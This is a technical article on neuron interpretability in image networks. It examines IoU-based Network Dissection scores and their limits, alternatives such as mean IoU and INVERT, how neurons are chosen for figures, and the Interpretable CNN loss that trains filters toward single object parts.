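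Not every picture in Broden has labels of every category, so a concept's overlap score is computed only from pictures with at least one label of its category. The texture labels all come from one of Broden's five datasets, so if a neuron is active on both striped patterns and car doors, its activity on doors in the street photographs doesn't lower its score for "striped".

It helps to split IoU into precision, *p*, and recall, *r*, measured here over areas instead of whole pictures:

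IoU = 1 / (1/*p* + 1/*r* − 1).

Only *p* shows whether the neuron responds to anything else, and the 0.5 per cent threshold limits *r* for large concepts. Reporting both removes much of the ambiguity. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports both for labels that may combine several concepts. With masks drawn by people, the average IoU for one range of activation was 0.29. About 65 per cent of the active area lay on the labelled regions (*p*), and the neurons were active on about 35 per cent of those regions (*r*). Masks from segmentation models gave nearly the same scores, with an IoU between 0.31 and 0.32, so the method may not need hand-labelled pixels.

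In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that even the best examples in *Network Dissection* reach an intersection over union (IoU) of only about 0.3, and that the threshold of 0.04 is not explained. In ResNet, which had the most detectors, only a small fraction of the neurons pass this threshold, and they match only about a quarter of the concepts. Up to 37 of them share the label "airplane".

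The objection to the 0.04 threshold is sound, because a neuron can pass it while being mostly active on other things. The 30 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score of 0.3 doesn't show how selective a neuron is unless we also know the size of the concept. A perfectly selective neuron would score 0.3 on a concept that covers 1.7 per cent of positions, but so would a neuron with only 46 per cent of its activity on a concept that covers 0.5 per cent. The 37 neurons for aeroplanes are consistent with the goal of one region per neuron, which allows several neurons to share a meaning. Freiesleben also requires that removing a neuron impair the network's use of the concept, which an overlap score can't test.

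### Labels that combine concepts

Allowing labels such as "dog OR car door" can expose a mixture. For the neuron that divides its activity between the two, this label scores 0.25, compared with 0.2 for either word alone. For the neuron active only on dogs, adding "OR car door" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25. A rise in score from the best single concept to the best pair is therefore evidence of a mixture, which the single-concept score alone doesn't provide. It isn't proof, because the score also rises for a neuron with one meaning that the vocabulary splits, such as wheels in a dataset that labels car wheels and bicycle wheels separately.

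*Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, the study with the unit for mountains and highways, introduced labels of this kind, which join concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. There are far too many formulas to score them all, so researchers have used beam search, which keeps the few best formulas of each length and extends only those. The search can miss the best pair if neither of its concepts is among the best single concepts.

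La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often this happens. They separate positions with exactly one label from positions with several, such as the pixel on the black cat's leg. For positions with one label, they calculate the effect of OR, AND or AND NOT exactly from the scores of the parts. For the rest, they calculate the best and worst possible outcomes, and discard any formula whose best outcome can't beat a formula already found. This search is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring label, and takes about as long as a thorough beam search. When the concepts in the dataset overlapped, between 10 and 40 per cent of the labels from beam search were not the highest-scoring ones. A published formula can therefore misdescribe a mixture because the search missed a better formula. La Rosa and Gilpin still describe the top 0.5 per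 cent of activations as the common choice of range, so the ceilings in the table apply to many of these labels too.

### Correcting for the size of the region

In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele trained each channel of a layer on a chosen concept, so they could check labels against known answers, which is rarely possible. They scored four of these channels with plain IoU and with mean IoU, their own version of it.

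| Trained concept | Best two labels by IoU | Best two labels by mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A person's hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
| A lamp's shade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
| A person's foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

All eight labels in the middle column pass the 0.04 threshold, but none is the trained concept. Four channels is a small sample, and training may not have fully succeeded, but the wrong labels follow a pattern. "Painted" covers an average of 1,087.5 pixels per picture, and "hair" only 93.8. Small errors in a mask can remove most of its overlap with a small region but little of its overlap with a large one.

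Mean IoU adds a second fraction for the positions where the neuron should be inactive. With *M*′ for the inactive positions and *L*′ for those outside the concept,

mean IoU = ½ (Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*| + Σ|*M*′ ∩ *L*′| / Σ|*M*′ ∪ *L*′|).

The second fraction drops when the neuron misses most of a large region. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of positions, all on painted surfaces, and painted surfaces cover 30 per cent of positions. The first fraction is 0.02 and the second is 0.70, so their mean is 0.36. For a small concept, the second fraction is close to 1 whatever the neuron does, so a neuron that is never active scores about 0.5. The scores of 0.53 to 0.58 in the table are therefore low, although they lead to better labels.

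Losch and colleagues also replace the fixed threshold. For every pair of channel and concept, they choose the threshold that gives the highest mean IoU:

*θ*\* = arg max over *θ* of mean IoU(*θ*).

A fixed quantile fails for a channel that outputs only 0 or 1. If the threshold is 1 and activations must exceed it, the mask is always empty. A fitted threshold solves this and also removes the ceilings on the overlap score, since the mask can grow to the size of the concept. But it can conceal a second meaning. If a neuron responds strongly to dogs and more weakly to car doors, the best threshold for "dog" lies between the two responses, so the mask excludes the doors and the label gets a perfect score.

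To summarise a layer without a cut-off like 0.04, which in their view gives "a false sense of security", they define a score called AUiC:

AUiC = 2 ∫ *F*(*ξ*) d*ξ*, from *ξ* = 0.5 to *ξ* = 1,

where *F*(*ξ*) is the share of channels whose best mean IoU is at least *ξ*. Working out the integral shows that each channel contributes twice the amount by which its best mean IoU exceeds 0.5. A perfect channel adds 1 and a channel at 0.55 adds 0.1, and the AUiC is the average. On parts of street scenes, ordinary layers of a segmentation network scored below 0.1.

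Neither score identifies mixed neurons. Suppose dogs and car doors each cover 1 per cent of positions, and a neuron is active at all of these positions and responds equally to both. Its mean IoU for "dog" is 0.74, higher than any value in the table of trained channels, and it adds 0.49 to the sum used to compute the AUiC.

### Ranking pictures instead of matching regions

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, drop the masks altogether. Their method, INVERT, needs only a list of the concepts in each picture. It reduces each activation map to its average and asks how well this number separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC):

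The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the picture with the concept has the higher activation, counting every possible pair of one picture with the concept and one without.

Chance is again 0.5, and the concept or formula with the highest AUC becomes the label.

The two methods can disagree completely. For neuron 205 in the third block of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the best label by IoU is "car", while the best by AUC is "ocean", which has an IoU of zero. Ocean scenes are among the nine pictures that activate the neuron most, and Bykov and colleagues conclude that "ocean" is the better explanation. But the comparison favours their method if they ranked the pictures by average activation, which is what INVERT uses. A neuron that responds moderately across the whole sea and strongly in small areas on cars would produce this disagreement, and neither label would describe it fully. The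 label "car" was also very weak. The best IoU scores in that block averaged 0.012 with little variation, so the neuron almost certainly scored below the 0.04 threshold.

The two scores disagree for other neurons too. Across four layers of two networks, their average correlation was only 0.21 to 0.34, even after the researchers excluded concepts with an IoU of zero.

The researchers also tested both methods on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because they are the classes the network was trained to recognise. In three image classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of the neurons, and Network Dissection for 19 to 20 per cent. That gap overstates the difference between the methods, because a classifier's output neurons produce one number per picture, which leaves no map to compare with a region, and because the researchers had made the masks from rectangular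 boxes. In two networks whose outputs do have positions, INVERT scored 98.8 per cent to Network Dissection's 95.1 in one, and both scored 95.2 in the other.

INVERT's labels depend heavily on how rare a concept is allowed to be. With no lower limit, a single narrow class usually has the highest AUC. For one neuron, the label was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When the researchers required the label to apply to at least 1 per cent of pictures, it became a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. The labels also depend on which concepts are available. Another neuron had the label "African chameleon" until the researchers added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and the concept "Chinese text", which became the new label with an AUC of 0.99. An overlap score would have the same weakness, as Bau and colleagues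 concede for concepts missing from Broden.

### Testing the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of the scores in use. Its first example is a neuron that activates only on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Scoring a label by the share of active pictures that show the concept rates "animal" as highly as "pet", so it doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. Labels can be too narrow if the score is instead the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron, because "dog" then does as well as "pet". IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

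Their two tests generalise this example. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random and the other adds wrong labels. A sound score should fall in both tests, but only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUC failed because it barely reacts to missing labels. Suppose that 1 per cent of pictures show dogs and a neuron ranks all of them above the rest, for an AUC of 1. If half of the dog labels are deleted, the unlabelled dogs make up only about one in 200 of the pictures not labelled as dogs, so the AUC is still about 0.997. If the neuron is active on exactly the dog pictures, the same deletion lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.5.

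This supports using IoU to choose between labels, though Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement. Network Dissection's fixed threshold also reduces IoU's advantage for large concepts. For a perfectly selective neuron and a concept covering 5 per cent of positions, deleting half of the labels lowers the IoU only from 0.10 to 0.09. A high IoU also doesn't prove that the label is complete. If the vocabulary had no word for pets, the neuron in the example would be labelled "dog" with a score of 0.67, and the label would omit its response to the cat.

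*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a finished label on new pictures by giving it to an image generator and comparing the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with those on a control set. In the second-to-last layers of six networks, the average AUC was 0.73 to 0.96 for labels from INVERT, 0.78 to 0.95 for those from CLIP-Dissect, which matches pictures to words with CLIP, and 0.44 to 0.65 for those from MILAN, which writes free descriptions. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT has an advantage because it selects its labels by AUC.

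The generated pictures show only what the label names, so the test can reject a wrong label but is unlikely to reject an incomplete one. For example, if a neuron labelled "dog" responds equally to dogs and car doors, a car door in one of every 100 control pictures lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.995.

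## What activation maps show at high, middle and low quantiles of IoU

Researchers usually publish a neuron's label and score alongside a few of its activation maps so that readers can check the label by eye. The value of this check depends on which neurons and images the researchers chose. They can choose neurons by quantile, a term with two meanings in this field.

To find IoU quantiles, researchers rank the neurons in a layer by each one's best IoU with any labelled concept, so the neuron at the 75% quantile scores higher than three quarters of the layer. An activation quantile instead sets the threshold for a single neuron, as with the top 0.5 per cent in Network Dissection. Because this threshold leaves 0.5 per cent of positions active in every neuron, one near the bottom of the IoU ranking has about as many active positions as one near the top. A map from a low IoU quantile therefore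 still has bright areas, but they match no label well.

### Choosing neurons by rank

The project page for Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, displays 30 "selected" units, two for each of five concepts in each of three networks. Their IoU ranges from 0.058 to 0.293, with a median of 0.138, all above the 0.04 threshold. The pictures show that such neurons exist, but not what the rest of the layer looks like.

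A fairer figure fixes the choice before anyone looks at a map:

1. Score every neuron in the layer on the same labelled pictures, with the same rule for the activation threshold.
2. Rank the neurons by their best IoU and take those at fixed quantiles, for example 95%, 75%, 50% and 25%. Use unrounded scores and settle ties at random.
3. Show every neuron's maps on pictures drawn by one rule, such as five with the strongest activations and five at random from those where the neuron is active.
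4. Do the same for each network in the comparison, at a similar layer.

Showing only the best neurons favours large layers, which have more chances of a lucky match. Suppose every neuron has a 1 per cent chance of matching some label well by luck. A layer of 70 neurons then has about an even chance of containing at least one lucky match, while a layer of 1,024 would contain about ten. A larger layer does not improve the median neuron's match in this way. The third step includes random pictures so that a neuron is not judged only by its strongest responses.

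### The units of an AlexNet trained on scenes

MIT CSAIL, which hosts the project, has published the label and IoU score of all 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. In one version of the network saved during training, 99 units reach the IoU threshold of 0.04 and together cover 61 concepts. The median unit is therefore below the threshold.

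The table gives quantiles calculated from the full list. The last three columns give the calculated share of the neuron's active area that lies on the labelled concept, assuming that the mask covers exactly 0.5 per cent of positions and the concept covers 0.5, 1 or 5 per cent.

| IoU quantile | IoU | Units at that rank | Concept covers 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unit | 0.19 | car | 32% | 48% | impossible |
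| 95% | 0.10 | five tied: grass, airplane, bed, food, fibrous | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| 75% | 0.05 | 25 tied, including horse, person and curtain | 10% | 14% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.03 | airport terminal, mountain | 6% | 9% | 32% |
| 25% | 0.02 | head, pitted | 4% | 6% | 22% |

If cars cover 1 per cent of positions, about half of the car unit's bright area lies on cars. For a concept of the same size, the share is about a quarter for a unit at the 95% quantile and less than a tenth for a unit at the median. Someone looking at random pictures that activate a median unit would therefore mostly see bright spots on something other than the labelled concept, although the pictures that activate it most strongly could match the label much better.

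For larger concepts, the same IoU score means higher precision, the share of a unit's active area that falls on the concept. Six of the nine units labelled "tree" pass the threshold, with scores from 0.04 to 0.06. If trees cover 5 per cent of positions, a unit that scores 0.06 has 62 per cent of its active area on trees, which would make it more selective than the car unit. Ranking units by IoU therefore partly ranks them by concept size, and a figure would be easier to read with the precision printed beside each map.

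Labels for whole scenes cluster at the bottom of the list. They account for 5 of the 99 units that pass, 36 of the 157 that don't, and 9 of the 20 whose score rounds to 0.01. A scene label covers the entire photograph, so a neuron that responds to one object typical of airport terminals can match only part of that area. If the neuron responded to a tenth of every terminal picture and nothing else, its IoU would be 0.1. The "airport terminal" unit at the median could therefore have compact, consistent maps.

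MIT CSAIL has also published the list for an earlier checkpoint, where 102 units pass and the quantiles are nearly the same, at 0.11, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. The car unit scores 0.19 in both. Of the 99 units that pass at the later checkpoint, 6 had a different label at the earlier one, compared with 30 of the other 157, so labels below the threshold were about three times as likely to change. Several changes in the first group are slight, such as "sofa" to "seat cushion". In the second group, one unit goes from "classroom" to "porous" and another from "horse" to "wood". Four fifths of the labels below the threshold still stayed the same, which suggests that many low scores reflect some stable property of the neuron, though the weights may just have hardly moved between the checkpoints.

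A unit can also score high by responding to something very simple. Early in training, 166 of the 384 units in the fourth layer (43 per cent) pass, according to another list from MIT CSAIL, compared with 39 per cent in the later list for the fifth layer. But these 166 units cover only 20 concepts, and at least 18 of the units are "grass" units with scores of 0.10 or more. An early filter for green texture could plausibly score well on grass. Bau and colleagues describe units that begin training with simple patterns or concepts such as "road" and later detect more complex ones such as "car". A figure by quantile should also give the number of different labels in the layer, because units near the 95% quantile would make this early layer look about as good as the trained one.

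A neuron's IoU rank is also only loosely related to whether the network answers correctly. In the image network studied in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, accuracy on the pictures that activate a neuron rose with the neuron's IoU, but the correlation was 0.31, so IoU accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell as IoU rose.

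### Reading a low-scoring map

A neuron with two clean meanings is more likely to be near the top of the IoU ranking than the bottom. Suppose a neuron divides its activity equally among several objects, each covering 1 per cent of positions. With two objects, its best IoU is 0.2, higher than any unit in the AlexNet lists. With eight it is 0.043, and with nine it falls below the threshold. Real neurons spill over outlines and miss many instances, so they do so with fewer objects, but a neuron must still mix many meanings to score low from mixing alone.

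Low scores have other causes. The concept may be missing from the labels, a limitation that Bau and colleagues acknowledge, or the activity may be scattered over edges and patches that have nothing in common. The size of the labelled region can also limit the score, because the threshold marks only 0.5 per cent of positions as active. This mask is too small to cover large regions and much bigger than very rare ones. If a concept covers 0.02 per cent of positions, a neuron that finds every instance can score at most 0.04, since the rest of its mask has to fall on something else.

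The threshold can also fail for neurons with unusual outputs. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, examined a layer whose channels output only 0 or 1. Network Dissection with its default settings assigned concepts to 4 of 25 channels, while their method, which fits the threshold to each concept, assigned concepts to 20.

The map narrows down the cause, and further pictures can separate the remaining possibilities.

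| Cause of the low score | What the maps look like | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated regions | Compact spots on different things | Group the active patches and score labels joined with OR |
| Concept missing from the labels | Compact spots on the same thing each time | Outline that thing in new pictures and score it |
| Scattered activity | Spots with no recurring content | Repeat with a second set of random pictures |
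| Very large region | Spots well inside the label's outline | Report precision, or let more positions count as active |
| Very rare region | Good match on the strongest pictures, then unrelated spots | Raise the threshold and add pictures of the concept |

One of the two units at the 25% quantile shows why IoU alone can't settle what a neuron responds to. Its label is "dog" at the earlier checkpoint and "head" at the later one, with an IoU of 0.02 both times. A neuron for dogs' heads would match both labels badly, since "dog" includes the body and "head" includes people's heads. So would a neuron that responds to dogs, people's faces and several other things. If the bright spots in the activation maps were on dogs' heads, testing the neuron on pictures of human faces and of dogs with their heads hidden would help distinguish these two explanations.

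Bykov and colleagues calculated the IoU that random labels would get by chance and found it to be very low. This is a lenient baseline for Network Dissection, which reports the best of more than a thousand labels for each neuron. A stricter baseline would be the IoU of the best label for each neuron in an untrained network, because that label is chosen from just as many candidates.

### Ordinary networks beside networks trained for single regions

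The procedure would be most useful for comparing an ordinary network with one trained so that each neuron responds to a single region. The neurons in published side-by-side figures are chosen differently. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues show the image regions that activate filters in the top layers of both kinds of network. They report that the filters in their networks were mainly active on a certain object part, while those in ordinary networks usually had no explicit meaning. These claims describe whole layers, so examples support them only if the reader knows where the filters shown rank.

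Losch and colleagues come closer because they rank the channels. They compare an ordinary network for labelling street scenes with two modified versions. One has 70 channels trained on labelled parts and materials, and the other allows only one channel in a group to be active at each position. For each version, they assign a colour to each of the 20 channels with the best mean IoU, then give every position in a photograph the colour of the most active of those channels. They show two photographs at three layers and nine more at the middle layer, without giving a rule for choosing the photographs.

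The ordinary network's coloured areas are irregular, though in later layers they begin to resemble buildings and cars. At the last layer, the version with labelled channels separates car wheels, bicycle wheels, car windows, legs and torsos. The version with competing channels produces coherent areas that follow the task's classes, such as road and building.

Taking the top 20 channels gives the ordinary network an advantage. Its middle layer has 1,024 channels and its late layer has 2,048, so the figure shows only the best 1 or 2 per cent. For the labelled version, 20 channels are 29 per cent of the layer. In the late layer with competing channels, only 17 were ever active, so the figure includes all 17. If the ordinary network still looks worse, the difference is probably real.

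Some of the disorder, however, could come from the colouring, which gives every position the colour of one of the 20 channels even if none of them responds much there. With only 20 of 2,048 channels shown, this must happen often. The competing channels avoid the problem because they are designed so that some channel is active at every position. The figure is reasonable evidence that the best channels differ, but it doesn't show what a channel at the median responds to.

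### Weaker activations of the same neuron

All the IoU quantiles so far depend on the top 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) raises the share of positions that count as active in steps from 0.5 to 50 per cent for 100 units of a ResNet18. The kinds of label the units receive change as the share grows.

Part of this change is automatic. If a neuron responds to dogs, which cover 1 per cent of positions, and the top 20 per cent of its activations count, its IoU for "dog" can be at most 0.05. A label that covers 20 per cent of positions, as "sky" might, would reach 0.11 by chance. The label could therefore change from "dog" to "sky" even if the neuron doesn't respond to sky.

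In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) treat weaker activations separately instead of adding them to the strong ones. For each neuron, they cluster the non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they make a mask of the positions whose activation falls within it, then search for the label of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with that mask. Using more than five ranges mostly produced repeated labels.

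The table gives their averages for the last layer of a ResNet18. "Default" labels are combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which recur across many neurons.

| Activation range | IoU | Active area that lies on the label | Label area that is active | Ranges with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
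| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The weakest activation range has the highest IoU and the least informative labels. When the researchers applied the method to untrained networks, every range received similarly uninformative labels, so they concluded that the search returns such labels when activations are random. The IoU is high because the mask and the label both cover large areas. A mask covering 34 per cent of positions and an unrelated label covering 54 per cent have an expected IoU of about 0.26. This is another reason to compare IoU only between neurons with masks of the same size.

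"Weak" here means close to zero. In a DenseNet161 layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, the default labels were concentrated in the middle range, at 95 per cent, and were rare at both ends.

Above the default ranges, La Rosa and colleagues found two patterns. Neuron 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. In other neurons of this type, the weaker activations often surround the object that produces the strong ones, so a map with a bright centre and a dimmer edge may show one object in its usual surroundings. Neuron 368 shows the second pattern, with unrelated labels such as windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. A map thresholded at the top 0.5 per cent would show only the meaning that belongs to the strongest range. NeuronLens found something similar for text categories. Preliminary experiments by La Rosa and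 colleagues suggested that the network uses several ranges in its decisions, so the weaker responses may matter too.

They also checked whether the labelled region itself produces the activation, by hiding everything else in the picture and comparing the neuron's activations before and after. In the strongest range, the average cosine similarity was 0.58, where 1 means an identical pattern. The surroundings therefore contribute a good deal to the activation even where the labels are most specific.

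Losch and colleagues measured how much a channel's match depends on the threshold. Their stability score compares the match at the best threshold with the match averaged over all thresholds, and equals 1 when the threshold makes no difference. Ordinary layers of one segmentation network scored between 0.03 and 0.10. Layers with competing channels scored about 0.94, largely because their outputs have only two values.

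La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic over the five ranges, though they call these judgements subjective. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* had found 31 per cent for the strongest activations alone. The difference doesn't show that weaker activations are more mixed, because if each of five ranges had an independent 31 per cent chance of revealing an unrelated concept, 84 per cent of neurons would reveal one in at least one range. The remaining 15 per cent, whose labels were related in every range, meet a much stricter standard than neurons that look consistent only at their strongest activations.

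## Training each filter toward one object part

In an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN), a filter in a late layer may be active on both the head and the leg of a cat. Overlap scores and activation maps can help identify such a filter, but they don't change it. The Interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues adds a loss to each filter in its late layers during training. This loss is low when the filter's activation map has a single compact peak on pictures of one category and little activity on pictures of other categories. Training uses the ordinary category labels, and nobody marks object parts in the pictures or decides in advance which part a filter should represent.

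### Templates and the mask

A filter's activation map *x* is an *n* × *n* grid of values, none of them negative. A cat's head can appear anywhere in a picture, so the method compares the map with *n*² templates, one for each position where the peak could be. The template for position *μ* is also an *n* × *n* grid, with the values

*t*ᵢⱼ = *τ* · max(1 − *βd*/*n*, −1),

where *d* is the number of steps along rows and columns from position [*i*, *j*] to *μ*. The value is *τ* at the peak, falls with distance and never goes below −*τ*. Zhang and colleagues set *τ* to 0.5/*n*² and *β* to 4. The template is then positive up to a quarter of the map's width from the peak, which gives a diamond covering about an eighth of a large map. One further template, the negative template *T*⁻, is −*τ* everywhere and represents pictures without the filter's part.

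When the network processes a picture, it finds the position *μ̂* with the highest activation and uses the template for that position as a mask:

*x*masked = max(*x* ∘ *T*μ̂, 0),

where ∘ multiplies the two grids position by position. Everything outside the diamond becomes zero, so the next layer receives only the area around the peak. The network does this for every picture, including those without the part, because it doesn't know the category at test time. The mask therefore ensures that each filter passes on one place per picture, whatever the filter responds to. If a filter is active on a cat's head and, far enough away, on its leg, the next layer receives only the stronger of the two.

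### The loss

The mask hides a second region, while the loss is meant to stop the filter from responding to it. The fit between a map and a template is the sum of their products, Σ *x*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢⱼ, which the method turns into a probability:

*p*(*x*|*T*) = exp(Σ *x*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢⱼ) / *Z*ₜ,

where *Z*ₜ is the sum of the same exponential over all training maps. The loss for a filter is the negative mutual information between its maps **X** and the templates **T**:

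Loss = −MI(**X**; **T**) = −Σₜ *p*(*T*) Σₓ *p*(*x*|*T*) log [*p*(*x*|*T*) / *p*(*x*)].

Mutual information measures how much a map reveals about which template applies. The method assigns all *n*² + 1 templates the same prior probability, so the loss is low when each map clearly fits one template better than the rest.

Zhang and colleagues show that the loss can be split into a constant and two entropies, which measure uncertainty:

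Loss = −*H*(**T**) + *H*(**T**′|**X**) + Σₓ *p*(**T**⁺, *x*) *H*(**T**⁺|*X* = *x*).

Here **T**⁺ is the set of positive templates, and **T**′ has only two options, "some positive template" and "the negative template". The inter-category entropy is

*H*(**T**′|**X**) = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) [*p*(**T**⁺|*x*) log *p*(**T**⁺|*x*) + *p*(*T*⁻|*x*) log *p*(*T*⁻|*x*)].

It is low when the map makes clear whether the picture belongs to the filter's category. The spatial entropy is

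*H*(**T**⁺|*X* = *x*) = −Σ *p̃*(*T*μ|*x*) log *p̃*(*T*μ|*x*), with *p̃*(*T*μ|*x*) = *p*(*T*μ|*x*) / *p*(**T**⁺|*x*),

where the sum runs over all positions *μ*. It is low when one position explains the map much better than any other.

To save computation, each training step uses only one target template per map. The method assigns each filter to the category whose pictures activate it most. For pictures in that category, the target is the template at the map's peak, and for all other pictures it is *T*⁻. If the map already fits the target better than average, the step raises activations where the target is positive and lowers them where it is negative. The network adds these adjustments to the ones from its classification loss.

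### A worked example

On a 3 × 3 map with *β* = 4 and *τ* = 0.5/9, the centre template has *τ* in the middle, −*τ*/3 at the four positions beside it and −*τ* in the corners. A corner template has *τ* in its own corner, −*τ*/3 at the two positions beside it and −*τ* at the other six. The table compares three maps, each with a total activity of 9.

| Map | Possible cause | Best fit with a positive template | Fit with the negative template |
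|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in the centre | a head | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4.5 in each of two opposite corners | a head and a leg | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 at every position | grass | −0.24 | −0.5 |

The first map's fit to the centre template is 9 × 0.5/9 = 0.5. For the head and leg, the best template is the one for either corner. That corner contributes 4.5*τ* and the opposite corner contributes −4.5*τ*, so the two regions cancel and the fit is zero.

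Suppose that *Z*ₜ is the same for every template. With activity this weak, the centre template gets a probability of 20 per cent for the first map (the head), and each of the two corner templates gets 14 per cent for the second (the head and leg). If all activations are ten times as strong, the centre template gets 99.5 per cent and the two corner templates get 46 per cent each. The spatial entropy, using natural logarithms, is then 0.04 for the first map and 1.04 for the second. A filter can therefore lower this entropy by concentrating its activity in one place, but a filter that already has one peak can also lower it just by making its activations larger.

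The loss penalises the original cat filter for responding to both parts in the same picture, but not for switching between them from picture to picture, because each map then fits a template at 0.5.

### Results against ordinary networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four convolutional networks, AlexNet and three versions of VGG. In each network, they applied it to the last convolutional layer and to a new layer they added on top. The pictures came from three datasets: 30 kinds of animal from ILSVRC 2013 with labelled heads and legs, about 11,800 birds from CUB200-2011, and six kinds of animal from Pascal VOC Part with outlined parts. They trained most of the networks to tell one category from all others, and some to sort pictures into several.

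Their part-interpretability score builds on Network Dissection. For each part, they calculate the share of pictures showing it in which the filter's active area overlaps the part with an IoU above 0.2. The filter's score is the highest of these shares. The table shows the results for single-category networks on Pascal VOC Part, averaged over the six animals.

| Network | Part interpretability: ordinary | Interpretable | Accuracy: ordinary | Interpretable |
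|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.40% | 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.82% | 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.74% | 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.66% | 95.39% |

The score rose for every network and animal except VGG-S on sheep, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251. It also rose in all the multi-category networks, for example from 0.710 to 0.938 in one version of VGG-16.

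But a filter can score high and still respond to more than one part, which is the fault the method is meant to fix. If a cat's head and leg are equally large and a filter covers both exactly, its IoU with the head is 0.5, so it passes on every picture and scores 1. Ordinary networks can therefore score well with mixed filters. For the Interpretable CNN, the researchers calculated the score after applying the mask, which had already removed distant second regions, so the score reflects only what the next layer receives and not everything the filter responds to.

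Accuracy fell in every single-category test, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points across the three datasets. The largest drop more than tripled VGG-16's error rate on Pascal VOC Part, from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent. In multi-category tests, the Interpretable CNN was always more accurate. VGG-S's accuracy, for instance, rose from 78.2 to 86.1 per cent on the six Pascal animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear meanings early in training makes later learning easier. The extra layer could also have helped, since the accuracy comparison doesn't include ordinary networks with an added layer.

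### How much the loss contributes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added the missing comparisons in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, but for a different measure, location instability. This measure is based on the distance from a filter's peak to a landmark such as the head, divided by the length of the image's diagonal. If the filter always responds to the same part, this distance should vary little between images. The score is the standard deviation of the distance, averaged over landmarks and filters, so lower is better.

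| Network | Ordinary | With an extra ordinary layer | With masks but no filter loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

These figures are for single-category networks on Pascal VOC Part. Nearly all the improvement appears without the filter loss, and in VGG-16 the loss makes the result slightly worse. The table describes the top layer, whose input the layer below has already masked. In that lower layer of VGG-16, the loss makes more difference, with instability falling from 0.139 in the ordinary network to 0.134 with masks alone and 0.126 with the full method.

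The extra layer alone accounts for much of the gain on birds, lowering VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097. The full method lowers it to 0.076.

Stronger evidence that the loss works comes from measurements that the mask can't improve by itself. The 2019 paper defines a filter's purity as the share of its activity, before masking, that falls in the positive area of the mask. On Pascal VOC Part, the loss raised purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M, and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. Activity spread evenly over the map would give a purity of about one eighth, so filters trained with the loss are far more concentrated than chance. Still, between 43 and 59 per cent of their activity falls outside that area, where the mask deletes it.

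The loss also makes filters more selective for one category. In one multi-category VGG-16, the average peak activation was 948.9 on a filter's own category and 81.5 on the others, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Without the loss, the values were 40.5 and 12.9, or about 3 to 1. Activations also became much stronger with the loss, which fits the worked example, where scaling up a single peak lowers the entropy.

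Location instability is an imperfect measure of meaning. Zhang and colleagues note that it assumes a fairly rigid body, so a snake's head and tail would make poor landmarks. In single-category tests, they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, so a filter that always peaked near the middle of the picture might also score well. They give no figure for such a filter. The measure also leaves out weaker responses, because it uses only the 100 pictures with the strongest activations for each landmark.

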